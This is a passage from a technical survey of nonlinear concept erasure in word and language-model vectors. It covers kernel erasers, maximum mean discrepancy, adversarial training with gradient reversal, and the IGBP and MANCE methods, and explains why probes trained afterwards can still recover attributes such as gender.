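For vectors of length 1 the picture is much milder, because $\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = 2 - 2x^\top y$ and the kernel becomes

$$\kappa(x,y) = e^{-2\gamma}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{(2\gamma)^k}{k!}\,(x^\top y)^k .$$

Comparing the weights degree by degree shows that a function allowed at gamma 0.1 needs a weight vector at most 1.22 times as long at gamma 0.3. Going from 0.3 to 0.1, the increase depends on the function's degree. The squared length of the weight vector doubles for a linear function and grows by a factor of 6 for a quadratic one and 18 for a cubic one, and the factor triples with each further degree.

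The formula also shows that the experiment's widest Gaussian kernel was close to linear. With gamma 0.1, the weights for degrees 1 to 3 are 0.164, 0.016 and 0.001, compared with 0.329, 0.099 and 0.020 with gamma 0.3. Ikeda (2006), in *Effects of Kernel Function on Nu Support Vector Machines in Extreme Cases*, analysed a variant of the SVM and found that its solution approaches that of a linear kernel when all the feature vectors are almost the same. A wide Gaussian kernel gives even unrelated words similar feature vectors. Keerthi and Lin, in *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel*, studied extreme values of both the width and the penalty, and concluded that a full search over the two makes a separate linear SVM unnecessary. A test with one Gaussian setting therefore covers much less than the name "Gaussian kernel" might suggest.

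The fact that a kernel's space excludes some functions may not matter for a fitted probe. A Gaussian probe's score is a sum of bumps, one centred on each training vector it uses. Minh (2012) proved in *Further properties of Gaussian Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* that, on a region of space, a Gaussian kernel's function space contains a bump whose gamma is $\mu$ times the kernel's own if and only if $0 < \mu < 2$. The space for gamma 0.2 therefore contains the individual bumps of the transfer probe, which have gamma 0.3, but the spaces for 0.1 and 0.15 do not. This limit disappears for vectors of length exactly 1. On those vectors, a bump with gamma 0.3 has a squared norm of 1 in its own space and at most 2.23 in the space for gamma 0.1, so any probe built from finitely many such bumps lies in both spaces. The vectors of the edited words may not have had length exactly 1, so Minh's limit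 could still have applied to them, but the difference in squared norm matters either way.

Laplace kernels give a cleaner test of the explanation based on different features. *Approximation beats concentration?* by Belkin (2018) gives a formula for a function's norm under a kernel in terms of the function's frequencies, meaning how rapidly it oscillates. The formula divides the squared strength of each frequency in the function by the kernel's strength at that frequency. For a Laplace kernel in one dimension, the kernel's strength at frequency $\omega$ is proportional to $\gamma/(\gamma^2+\omega^2)$. The ratio of these strengths for two values of gamma always stays between $\gamma_1/\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_2/\gamma_1$, and a similar bound holds in any fixed number of dimensions. All Laplace kernels therefore allow the same functions but give them different norms, so a change in the set of available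 functions cannot explain why the matched Laplace probe's accuracy rose from 62% to 88% as gamma doubled. *On the Inclusion Relation of Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2011) examines when one kernel's set of functions contains another's, for six common kernels including the Gaussian and the Laplace.

Belkin also studied how much a penalty restricts smooth kernels such as the Gaussian. The length of the weight vector must grow nearly exponentially with the number of points that a probe can label in every possible way with a set margin. He concludes that even a mild penalty severely limits what these kernels can fit, at least when the dimension is not very high. His bound is too weak to be of much use in 300 dimensions, although he notes that data may have a much lower effective dimension. He also reports that Laplace kernels fit randomly assigned labels far more easily than smooth kernels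 do, and that ReLU networks behave similarly to Laplace kernels. This may partly explain why the MLP in the 2022 experiment recovered gender after every erasure.

### The weight on products of two coordinates

The two expansions put polynomial and Gaussian probes on the same scale. Once an eraser has removed most of the linear signal, products of two coordinates are the simplest features that can still reveal gender. The table sorts the probes by the weight they give to these products, using the word vectors' original length of 1 for the Gaussian kernel. Most rows show probes that used the eraser's own kernel and settings. The last two rows show the transfer test's fixed probes, applied to the output of the polynomial and Gaussian erasers.

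| Probe | Weight on degree 2 | Accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, degree 2, $\gamma=0.1$ | 0.010 | 49% |
| Gaussian, $\gamma=0.1$ | 0.016 | 49% |
| Polynomial, degree 2, $\gamma=0.15$ | 0.023 | 54–56% |
| Polynomial, degree 3, $\gamma=0.1$, $\alpha=0.8$ | 0.024 | 53% |
| Polynomial, degree 3, $\gamma=0.1$, $\alpha=1$ | 0.030 | 65% |
| Gaussian, $\gamma=0.15$ | 0.033 | 68% |
| Polynomial, degree 3, $\gamma=0.1$, $\alpha=1.2$ | 0.036 | 72% |
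| Gaussian, $\gamma=0.2$ | 0.054 | 89% |
| Polynomial, degree 3, $\gamma=0.15$, $\alpha=0.8$ | 0.054 | 88% |
| Polynomial, degree 3, $\gamma=0.15$, $\alpha=1.2$ | 0.081 | 93% |
| Gaussian, $\gamma=0.3$ (transfer) | 0.099 | 96% |
| Polynomial, degree 3, $\gamma=0.5$, $\alpha=0.3$ (transfer) | 0.225 | 98% |

Across both types of kernel, accuracy follows the weight given to products of two coordinates almost perfectly. The transfer probes follow the same trend, even though they were tested on vectors edited with a different setting or a different kernel. The sigmoid probe does too, since with $\alpha = 0$ it gives these products no weight, because tanh is an odd function, and its accuracy stayed at 49% throughout.

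The effect of $\alpha$ suggests that the absolute weight of quadratic features matters, not just their share of all the nonconstant features. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.8 to 1.2 in the degree-3 kernel with gamma 0.1 reduces that share, because the weight of linear features grows faster. If only the share mattered, the probe should have become more linear and less successful. Its accuracy instead rose from 53% to 72%, as expected under a fixed penalty, which restricts quadratic functions less when their absolute weight is larger.

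This comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the eraser changed along with the matched probe, the weights on higher degrees also rose, and the SVMs may not all have used the same penalty. But the choice between polynomial and Gaussian erasers hardly affected the strong probes, so the simplest explanation is that the probes differed mainly in their ability to find a signal that all these erasers left behind.

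### Two groups with the same first three moments

Some kernels miss a difference no matter how light the penalty is. Suppose erasure leaves a single number $x$ for each biography, and half the biographies are of women and half of men. For women, $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, and for men it is 1 or −1 with equal probability.

In both groups, the average of $x$ is 0, the average of $x^2$ is 1, and the average of $x^3$ is 0. A probe that is linear in $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$ therefore does no better than a constant guess under any convex loss. This holds for every setting of the degree-3 polynomial kernel, with or without a penalty. The groups first differ in the average of $x^4$, which is 3 for women and 1 for men.

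Adding $x^4$ lets least-squares regression find some of the difference. Over both groups together, $x^2$ has variance 1, $x^4$ has variance 49, and their covariance is 6. Subtracting the part of $x^4$ that $x^2$ predicts leaves

$$h(x) = x^4 - 6x^2 + 4,$$

which has variance 13 and averages 1 for women and −1 for men. The best prediction of the probability that a biography describes a woman is then $\tfrac{1}{2} + h(x)/26$, and it explains a fraction $R^2 = 1/13$ of the variance in the label. That looks like a weak signal. However, guessing "woman" whenever $h(x)$ is positive gives the right answer for every man and 64% of women, an accuracy of 82%.

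Changing the loss can produce a much more accurate probe from the same family of functions that gave 82%. The score $-1 + c(x^2-1)^2$ is a polynomial of degree 4. It equals −1 for every man, and for any woman whose $x$ is not exactly 1 or −1 it grows without limit as $c$ increases. Guessing "woman" when this score is positive is right 97.6% of the time with $c = 100$ and 99.8% with $c = 10{,}000$. An SVM without a penalty can therefore bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero by increasing $c$. Least squares does not produce these large scores because it counts a score far above the label as an error, and an SVM with a penalty stops at some moderate $c$.

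The choice of loss matters even before we add $x^4$. The rule "man if $x^2$ is at least 1" uses only a degree-2 feature and correctly classifies all the men and 68% of the women, an accuracy of 84%. As in the example with the values 1 and −9, fitting with a convex loss would not find this rule, but a direct search for the most accurate threshold would.

A Gaussian kernel can distinguish the groups at any width, but the width determines how easy the difference is to detect. The function $\kappa(x,1) + \kappa(x,-1)$ measures how close $x$ is to the two values that men can have. With a wide kernel (gamma 0.1), its average is 1.680 for women and 1.670 for men. With a narrow kernel (gamma 10), the averages are 0.27 and 1.00. A penalty or a small sample can easily hide the difference from a probe that uses the wide kernel.

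### Characteristic kernels and maximum mean discrepancy

The general measure behind this comparison is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) developed in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. It takes all the functions whose weight vector has length 1 or less and finds the largest difference between the two groups' averages that any of them produces. For a kernel, this equals the distance between the groups' average feature vectors, or mean embeddings. If $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the first group, and $y$ and $y'$ from the second, then

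$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(x,x') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(x,y) + \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(y,y').$$

The witness function is the function that produces the largest difference. Its value at a point is proportional to the point's average similarity to the first group minus its average similarity to the second. Gretton and colleagues illustrated this by comparing a normal distribution with one that had the same mean and variance but a sharper peak and heavier tails. Using 20,000 draws and a Gaussian kernel, they obtained a smooth witness function that was negative at the centre and in the tails, where the peaked distribution had more mass, and positive in between.

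Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic for every positive gamma, which means that the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. An eraser that reduced the MMD between women's and men's edited vectors to exactly zero would therefore make the vectors independent of gender. The degree-2 polynomial kernel is not characteristic, because it cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance but different fourth moments.

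A universal kernel is one whose functions can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired. Gretton and colleagues show that universal kernels are characteristic on such regions, and *Universality, Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures* (Sriperumbudur and Fukumizu, 2010) works out the relation between the two properties more generally. Steinwart's *On the Influence of the Kernel* proves that the accuracy of an SVM probe with a universal kernel approaches the best possible as the data grow, for a large class of problems, provided that the penalty is chosen well. This result covers Gaussian kernels of every width, since they are all universal, but it sets no limit on how much data the probe may need.

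For the normal and two-point groups, the squared MMD is 0.00055 with gamma 0.1 and 0.385 with gamma 10. Only gamma differs between the two calculations, and an ideal probe can separate the groups almost perfectly. A tiny MMD therefore does not imply tiny leakage. Only an MMD of exactly zero guarantees independence, and the size of a nonzero value depends heavily on the kernel.

*Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, 2009) explains that distributions can lie close together in the embedding space when they differ only at high frequencies. In the example, men and women differ in this way at frequency $\pi$, where the average of $\cos(\pi x)$ is 0.007 for women and −1 for men. A Gaussian kernel weights frequency $\omega$ by $e^{-\omega^2/(4\gamma)}$ relative to frequency zero, so the weight at $\omega = \pi$ is about $2 \times 10^{-11}$ when $\gamma = 0.1$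 and 0.78 when $\gamma = 10$.

Noise from finite samples can hide a small MMD. At gamma 0.1, the squared distance between the mean embeddings of two samples of 100 numbers from the same normal distribution averages 0.0031. This is more than five times the true squared MMD between the women and men in the example. At gamma 10, the noise rises to 0.017, but the true squared MMD is more than 20 times the noise.

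### Why the Gaussian kernel did not deliver independence

The 2022 Gaussian eraser made the average projected features, $P\Phi(x)$, almost equal for the two genders. However, the guarantee of independence applies only to $\Phi(r(x))$, the features of actual edited vectors.

Deleting one direction from the Gaussian features can equalise the averages and still preserve all the information in $x$. In the example, the deleted direction is the difference between the women's and the men's mean embeddings. Two different numbers $x$ and $x'$ would have the same edited features only if $\Phi(x) - \Phi(x')$ were a multiple of that direction. It never is, because the Gaussian kernel also maps distinct differences between distributions to distinct vectors, and the difference between two single points is not a multiple of the difference between a normal and a two-point distribution. Each $x$ therefore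 has its own edited features, and a flexible enough probe can use them to recover $x$ and then gender.

The features were also approximate, and no finite list of features, such as the eraser's 1,024 numbers per word, can be characteristic on a continuous space. Among any 1,026 different vectors, some can always be divided into two groups and assigned probabilities so that both groups have the same average features. This is possible because equal total probability and equal averages of 1,024 features impose only 1,025 linear conditions. The groups share no vector, so a probe that can identify individual vectors would still separate them perfectly. Real words may not fall into such a pattern, but equal averages of the 1,024 features cannot rule it out.

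The wide kernels made it too easy for the approximation to reach a small error. At gamma 0.1, features of degree 3 and above make up only about 0.1% of the feature vector's squared length for a word vector of length 1, compared with 2.3% at gamma 0.3. An eraser can therefore reach a small error at gamma 0.1 while leaving nearly all the higher-degree differences in place. Converting the edited features back into word vectors added a separate error.

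A much narrower kernel would not have been a simple fix. With gamma 10, two word vectors of length 1 at right angles have a similarity of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, so each word is similar to almost nothing but itself. Ikeda found that when all the feature vectors are nearly orthogonal, the SVM's solution is close to the centre of gravity of the training examples. For a new word unlike any training word, a probe's score is then close to its constant term, whatever the word's gender. An eraser fitted with the same kernel would have equally little information about how to edit such a word. The kernel must be wide enough to make related words similar enough to learn from, and the number of available words limits how narrow it can be. Gretton and colleagues show that even a test whose errors vanish with unlimited data has no guaranteed performance at a fixed sample size without assumptions about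 the distributions.

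## Erasers trained against a probe, and probes trained afterwards

A kernel eraser uses features that its designer chose in advance. In adversarial training, a neural network probe learns its own features for detecting the concept, while another network learns to produce vectors on which the probe fails. A new probe trained on the finished vectors often recovers the concept, even if it has the same design as the first probe. This is surprising because adversarial training should work against every kind of nonlinearity that the first probe can represent.

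### Training with a reversed gradient

The usual set-up has three networks that train together. An encoder $h$ turns a text $x$ into a vector, a task classifier $c$ uses the vector to predict a label $y$ such as sentiment, and a probe $a$ uses it to predict the concept $z$. The encoder is also the eraser, since it learns to leave the concept out of its vectors. Training changes the probe to lower its own loss, $L(a(h(x)), z)$, and changes the encoder and classifier to lower

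$$L(c(h(x)), y) \;-\; \lambda\, L(a(h(x)), z),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much defeating the probe counts against doing the task well.

For each batch of texts, the encoder computes the vectors, and the probe and the task classifier make predictions from them. The probe's weights then change to reduce its errors. The same calculation gives a gradient for each vector, which shows how to change the vector to make the probe more accurate. A gradient-reversal layer, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015, multiplies this gradient by $-\lambda$ before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder changes to make the probe less accurate. The task classifier's gradient reaches the encoder unreversed, which keeps the vectors useful for the task.

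Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, showed what this procedure would achieve with a perfect probe. The mutual information between the vector and the concept is

$$I(h(X); Z) = H(Z) - \inf_{q}\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(Z \mid h(X))\big].$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the concept before seeing the vector, and the second term is the lowest cross-entropy loss that any probe can reach. Raising the best possible probe's loss therefore removes information. A weaker probe has a higher loss, so using its loss in the formula underestimates the information. With two equally common groups, a probe loss of 0.693 makes the estimate zero, whatever the vectors contain. The encoder can raise the loss to 0.693 by removing gender information or by keeping the probe from finding it, and the training objective rewards both equally.

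### How a probe stays at chance while the concept remains

A very simple change to the encoder can be enough to keep the probe inaccurate. Suppose the encoder reduces each text to a single number, 3 for women and 1 for men, and the probe guesses "woman" for anything above 2. If the encoder adds 1.5 to every number, the probe guesses "woman" every time and its accuracy falls to 50%. The gap between women and men hasn't changed, so a new probe with its threshold at 3.5 makes no mistakes.

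The training probe can move its own threshold in response, but then the encoder moves again. A small model shows that this chase need not end. Let the encoder output $a$ for women and $-a$ for men, and let the probe multiply the output by a weight $w$ and guess "woman" when the result is positive. If both sides follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss continuously, at equal speed and with no other task, then

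$$\frac{dw}{dt} = s\,a, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = -s\,w, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{wa}}.$$

The sum $w^2 + a^2$ never changes, so the pair $(w, a)$ moves round a circle and never settles at $a = 0$, where the concept would be gone. Starting from $w = 0.3$ and $a = 0.4$, the probe classifies everyone correctly about 52% of the time and everyone wrongly the rest. A fresh probe would classify everyone correctly except at the two instants in each lap when $a$ passes through zero. With steps of finite size, the pair slowly spirals outwards, so the groups drift further apart on average.

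The training probe also gets a limited number of updates, typically one for each update of the encoder, and each starts from weights fitted to an earlier version of the vectors. An attacker can train a new probe for as long as they like on the finished vectors, which no longer change.

### The 2018 test on tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured this gap on Twitter messages. They deleted the emojis and user mentions from the tweets, then trained an encoder on one of two tasks: predicting whether a tweet had contained a positive or negative emoji, or predicting whether it had mentioned another user. The encoder was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word.

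They tried to remove a tweet author's race, gender or age, each as a binary attribute. The race labels came from an earlier corpus, where they were inferred from location and wording, so they are proxies based on dialect. Gender and age (18–34 against 35 and over) came from 436 users whom annotators had looked up on LinkedIn. Each experiment used at least 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for evaluation, balanced so that chance accuracy was 50% for both the task and the attribute.

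The training probe and the probe trained afterwards on the finished vectors were both perceptrons with one hidden layer of 300 units, and they used the same tweets. The table gives accuracy on the attribute, except in the last column, which gives how far the training probe's accuracy was from 50%, derived from the gaps that the paper reports.

| Task and attribute | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after | Training probe's distance from 50% |
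|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% | 1.0 |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% | 3.9 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% | 0.5 |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% | 0.4 |

Adversarial training removed 59% of the attacker's advantage over chance in the first row, but only 16% for gender and 22% for age. The training probe's scores barely reflected this difference. For gender, it scored half a point from chance, while an identical network trained afterwards scored 8.5 points above chance.

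The two probes had the same design, so a difference between probe families cannot explain this gap. Overfitting cannot explain it either. If the encoder had removed the attribute only from the tweets it trained on, an attacker restricted to those tweets should have failed. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%, and accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker for race in the sentiment task did better than before, at 59.7%.

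The average accuracy of 56% hides large differences between tweets. The authors repeated the sentiment and race experiment ten times and looked for tweets that at least nine of the ten attackers labeled the same way. They found 946, and the shared label was correct for 776 (82%). Words found only in these tweets were rarer than words found only in tweets on which the attackers split evenly. The authors suspect that rare words received too few updates during training for the encoder to learn to remove the information they carry. However, when they combined parts of a leaky encoder with parts of a better-protected one, they found that most of the leakage came from the recurrent network rather than the word vectors it takes as input.

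### Larger, heavier and more numerous training probes

An obvious response is to make the training probe stronger. Elazar and Goldberg widened its hidden layer to up to 8,000 units, raised $\lambda$ to up to 5, and trained several probes at once from different starting weights. The attacker kept its 300 hidden units. The table shows how far the attacker's accuracy was from 50% under some of these settings, counting accuracies below 50% as equally informative.

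| Training probe | Sentiment, race | Mention, gender | Mention, age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| 300 units, $\lambda = 1$ | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| 500 units | 6.7 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| 5,000 units | 6.2 | 5.6 | 10.2 |
| 8,000 units | 7.1 | 5.4 | 9.8 |
| $\lambda = 1.5$ | 7.4 | 4.9 | 6.8 |
| $\lambda = 3$ | 10.2 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| $\lambda = 5$ | task failed | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Two probes | 7.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
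| Five probes | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

No setting was best for all three attributes, and none reduced the attacker's accuracy to chance. A probe with 5,000 units left age slightly easier to recover than training without any probe. The paper reports one number per setting, so some of this irregularity may be variation between runs. Using five probes improved on the standard set-up in every column, but with ten the encoder could not learn the main task at all. There was no further improvement from resetting the probe's weights every few passes, adding hidden layers, or letting the probe train alone for a while before its gradient reached the encoder.

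The same remedies were less reliable when the attribute was correlated with the task. In a version of the sentiment data where race was unevenly distributed between positive and negative tweets, the standard probe reduced the attacker's advantage from 23.5 points to 10.6. Every wider probe did worse, leaving 13.8 to 19.4 points. Every larger $\lambda$ also did worse. Using five probes reduced the advantage to 8.6 points, but using two left it at 20.8.

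Moyer and colleagues instead varied the probe. They trained probes with zero to three hidden layers on vectors of US census records from which earlier methods were supposed to have removed gender. Always guessing the majority gender is right 67.5% of the time. On vectors from an adversarially trained encoder, a probe trained afterwards reached 88.8%, although the probe trained alongside the encoder predicted gender badly. A probe trained afterwards also reached 88.2% on vectors from the Variational Fair Autoencoder (VFAE), which penalises the maximum mean discrepancy between groups and uses no adversary. The VFAE paper had reported low leakage using logistic regression. Moyer and colleagues could reproduce that result with logistic regression, but not with a deeper probe. Their own method, which minimises an upper bound on mutual information, gave the lowest leakage at every probe depth,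 but probe accuracy was still 77.6%.

Later work still cites the more favorable figures. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) compares methods on the same census data using a table compiled from earlier papers, and lists an adversary accuracy of 67% for VFAE. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but a reader of that table would conclude that VFAE leaks nothing. The failure also persists in newer work. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), a plain logistic regression trained after gradient reversal still recovered considerable information about the attributes, though in most cases less as the adversary's weight increased.

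### Refitting the probe after each edit

A probe is easier to train if the vectors don't change during training. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) introduces an eraser based on this principle, called Iterative Gradient-Based Projection (IGBP). IGBP edits a language model's finished vectors in rounds, without changing the model itself. In each round, it trains a new perceptron on the current vectors until the perceptron predicts the concept, freezes it, and moves every vector to the perceptron's decision boundary.

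The size of the move matters. Let $f(x)$ be the probe's score, which is positive for one group and negative for the other, and let $p$ be the probability that it gives to the correct label. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient is proportional to $1 - p$. A vector that the probe classifies with 99% confidence therefore gets a push 40 times weaker than one classified with 60% confidence, although it reveals far more. IGBP replaces the loss with $\tfrac{1}{2} f(x)^2$, whose gradient grows with confidence, and takes the step

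$$x' = x - \frac{f(x)}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2}\, \nabla f(x).$$

For a linear probe, this step moves the vector exactly onto the decision boundary, and the method reduces to INLP, the iterative linear eraser from *Null It Out*. The perceptron in IGBP has ReLU units, which make its score linear within each of many small regions. The step reaches the boundary exactly if the vector stays in its original region, and otherwise only approximately.

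Even if IGBP moves every vector exactly onto a probe's decision boundary, it stops only that probe from recovering gender. Women's and men's vectors may still lie on different parts of the boundary, where another probe could separate them, so IGBP needs further rounds.

Iskander and colleagues also tested the result with a different type of probe, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel. On the GloVe words, the SVM recovered gender with 69.9% accuracy after IGBP, compared with 92.5% after R-LACE, 94.4% after INLP and 96.2% after kernel erasure. IGBP also reduced the association between gender and science in the WEAT test to 0.19, compared with 0.74 after kernel erasure. So erasure against a perceptron partly carried over to a Gaussian kernel, and did so much better than the kernel erasers carried over to anything strongly nonlinear. But the SVM's accuracy after IGBP was still about 20 points above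 chance. Without a perceptron's accuracy on the same vectors, it isn't clear how much of that gap is due to poor transfer and how much a perceptron could also have recovered.

### MANCE

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) keep the refitted probe but restrict where the vectors can be moved. They hypothesize that the vectors a model produces from natural inputs lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. Moving a vector off that surface would damage other information in it, so each edit should follow the surface.

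The method runs for 60 rounds. Every eighth round, starting with the first, it trains a new perceptron from scratch on the edited vectors, which makes eight perceptrons in all. In each round it then does the following for every vector $x$:

1. It finds the nearest neighbours of $x$ among the original, unedited vectors, and computes the main directions in which these neighbours vary. Those directions approximate the surface near $x$.
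2. It takes the gradient of the perceptron's score at $x$, keeps only the part that lies along these directions, and gives more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more. Scaled to length 1, the result is $\hat u$.
3. It changes the vector to $x - \lambda \langle x, \hat u\rangle \hat u$, where $\lambda$ is as large as possible without exceeding 64 or moving $x$ by more than a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours.

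With $\lambda = 1$, the third step would delete the component of $x$ along $\hat u$. In the experiments on text, $\lambda$ averaged 29. A typical step therefore reverses this component and makes it much larger, although the limit on distance keeps the movement short.

Two variants first use a formula to erase what they can. MANCE+ begins with LEACE, which equalises the group means. MANCE++ also deletes the two directions in which the groups' covariances differ most, a step called CovMatch.

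The evaluation covers 119 settings. Thirty-nine pair each of 13 language models, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, with one of three concepts: gender in the biographies, sycophancy (giving users the answers they seem to want), and the safety of a response. The vectors come from the middle layer of each model. The other 80 settings use image vectors from CLIP. Each of 40 facial attributes is erased in two settings, one with five control attributes weakly correlated with it and the other with five strongly correlated with it.

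Each comparison has a budget that limits damage to other information. For gender, the control concept is profession, and a budget of 1 point means accuracy on profession may fall by at most 1 percentage point. The next table gives average leakage in points for the text settings. Its last two columns cover the tightest and loosest budgets. Among the settings where the method met the budget, they show how many had the probe end within half a point of chance.

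| Method | Leakage, budget 1 | Leakage, budget 3 | Leakage, budget 5 | Leakage, budget 10 | At chance, budget 1 | At chance, budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 5 of 38 | 5 of 39 |
| LEACE and CovMatch | 9.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 12 of 30 | 16 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 13.8 | 13.7 | 13.6 | 7 of 38 | 8 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 4 of 37 | 4 of 38 |
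| Obliviator | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 13 of 39 | 17 of 39 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 13 of 35 | 28 of 39 |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 23 of 38 | 30 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19 of 33 | 35 of 39 |

At every budget, MANCE++ outperforms Obliviator, Akbari and colleagues' method for reducing statistical dependence on the concept. IGBP's 9.4 points were measured with a perceptron, the type of probe that IGBP trains against, so refitting alone did not guarantee protection even within that type.

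Gender accounts for most of the difference between MANCE++ and Obliviator. With a budget of 5 points, MANCE++ brought the gender probe to chance for 12 of the 13 language models, and Obliviator did so for none. Obliviator left 24.6 points of leakage on Mistral-7B's vectors. For safety, the difference comes partly from the counting rule. In at least five safety settings, the probe scored 0.7 or 0.8 points below chance after Obliviator. These settings count as failures to reach chance, although the probe found nothing useful in them.

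The averages for a budget of 1 point also cover different settings, because MANCE++'s average leaves out six cases where it exceeded that budget. It is also unclear how many settings Obliviator's average covers, because another table in the paper lists it as meeting the 1-point budget in only 13 settings, with no leakage in any of them. The results for individual settings agree with the figures above.

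In the image experiments, the success of MANCE++ depended heavily on what the edit had to preserve. With weakly correlated controls and a budget of 3 points, it left no leakage on average. With strongly correlated controls, such as wearing lipstick and heavy makeup, it failed completely on the attribute "male". Even with a budget of 5 points, the probe remained 37.3 points above chance, exactly as after LEACE. Average leakage with the strongly correlated controls was only 2.5 points because many of the other attributes are rare or easy to remove.

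Avitan and colleagues attribute the gains to the restriction to the surface. Their control used the same preprocessing and perceptrons without the restriction, and it left 5.7 to 10.0 points of leakage and often exceeded the budget. But the control also dropped the limit on distance and used $\lambda = 29.31$ for every vector, which moves a vector with a large component along $\hat u$ very far. Short steps may therefore explain part of the gain. Their estimates of dimension also suggest this, since they were 34 to 53 for sycophancy but 365 to 461 for gender, where MANCE++ had its clearest advantage.

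### The probe that measured MANCE's leakage

The perceptrons that guide MANCE have 512 hidden units and train for 800 steps. The perceptron that measures leakage afterwards has 128 hidden units and trains for at most 200 steps. Each result comes from the round with the least leakage within the budget. A network with 512 hidden units can compute anything that an otherwise identical one with 128 can, so the test covers only functions that the guiding perceptrons could already compute, and it uses less training to search them. In Elazar and Goldberg's standard set-up from 2018, the attacker at least had the same design as the training probe.

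One of the paper's results shows that the measuring probe can miss information that a probe of its size could recover. For gender in Gemma-3-12B, the probe's accuracy was 53.9% after LEACE, which is exactly chance, but 60.6% after LEACE and CovMatch together. CovMatch only deletes directions from the vectors that LEACE produced, so it cannot add information about gender. The first layer of a perceptron could perform the same deletion, so some perceptron with 128 hidden units would also reach about 60.6% on the LEACE vectors, but 200 steps of training did not find it. The paper's 53.9% for MANCE++ on the same model comes from the same kind of probe.

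Neither the main experiments nor the appendices measure leakage with any other type of probe, such as a kernel SVM, a deeper network, or a perceptron as large as those that guided the erasure. The comparisons with IGBP and Obliviator also use the small perceptron, so the ranking of the methods could change under a stronger probe.

The main limit, which Avitan and colleagues acknowledge, is that their leakage figures are measurements under a fixed probe protocol and do not guarantee that nobody can recover the concept. They also note that their measure of damage covers only the control concepts they chose, that their estimate of the surface gets worse where original vectors are sparse or the surface bends sharply, and that the method is slow. Erasing gender from one model's vectors took about eight minutes, against 24 seconds for Obliviator. A natural next test for MANCE++ would be the Gaussian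 SVM that still detected gender in IGBP's word vectors.

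## How an eraser can hide a concept without removing it

A probe may score at chance because it is too small or trains too briefly, like the perceptron that measured MANCE's leakage. It may also fail because the eraser has rearranged the vectors so that they still encode gender, but in a form most probes cannot learn. Simai and colleagues write that earlier nonlinear methods leave it uncertain whether the concept was removed or only hidden.

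### The data-processing inequality

An eraser that computes the edited vector from the original alone cannot add information about the concept. What it removes is the last term of

$$I(r(X); Z) \;=\; I(X; Z) \;-\; I(X; Z \mid r(X)).$$

The last term is the information about gender that the original vector adds once the edited vector is known. The identity comes from calculating the information about gender in both vectors together in two ways. If we start with the original, the edited vector adds nothing, because the original determines it. If we start with the edited vector, the original adds the last term. That term is never negative, so $I(r(X); Z) \le I(X; Z)$, which is the data-processing inequality.

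The two sides are equal when the edited vector contains all the information about gender that the original did. This always holds for an invertible eraser $r$, which never maps two different vectors to the same one. If a probe $f$ works on the original vectors, then $f(r^{-1}(y))$ makes the same predictions from the edited vector $y$. Before erasure, a linear probe classified over 99% of the GloVe words correctly. After any invertible edit, some function of the edited vectors therefore classifies the same words correctly, even if every probe anyone trains scores 50%.

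### Scrambled points and encrypted vectors

Suppose 1,000 people are numbered, women from 1 to 500 and men from 501 to 1,000. An eraser doubles every number and subtracts 1,001 from any result above 1,000. The women now have the even numbers and the men have the odd ones. The difference between the group averages falls from 500 to 1, and no cut-off classifies more than 50.1% of people correctly. A probe that predicts each person's gender from the person with the nearest number is always wrong if it assumes they match. But a probe that checks whether the number is even is always right, and multiplying each new number by 501 and taking the remainder after division by 1,001 restores the original numbers.

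Akbari and colleagues argue more generally that shuffling the two groups' vectors among each other is not enough to erase a concept, because the shuffle may be invertible. Erasure requires the two groups to have the same distribution. In the example, an eraser could achieve this by subtracting 500 from each man's number. Every number from 1 to 500 would then belong to one woman and one man, so no probe could distinguish them by their number.

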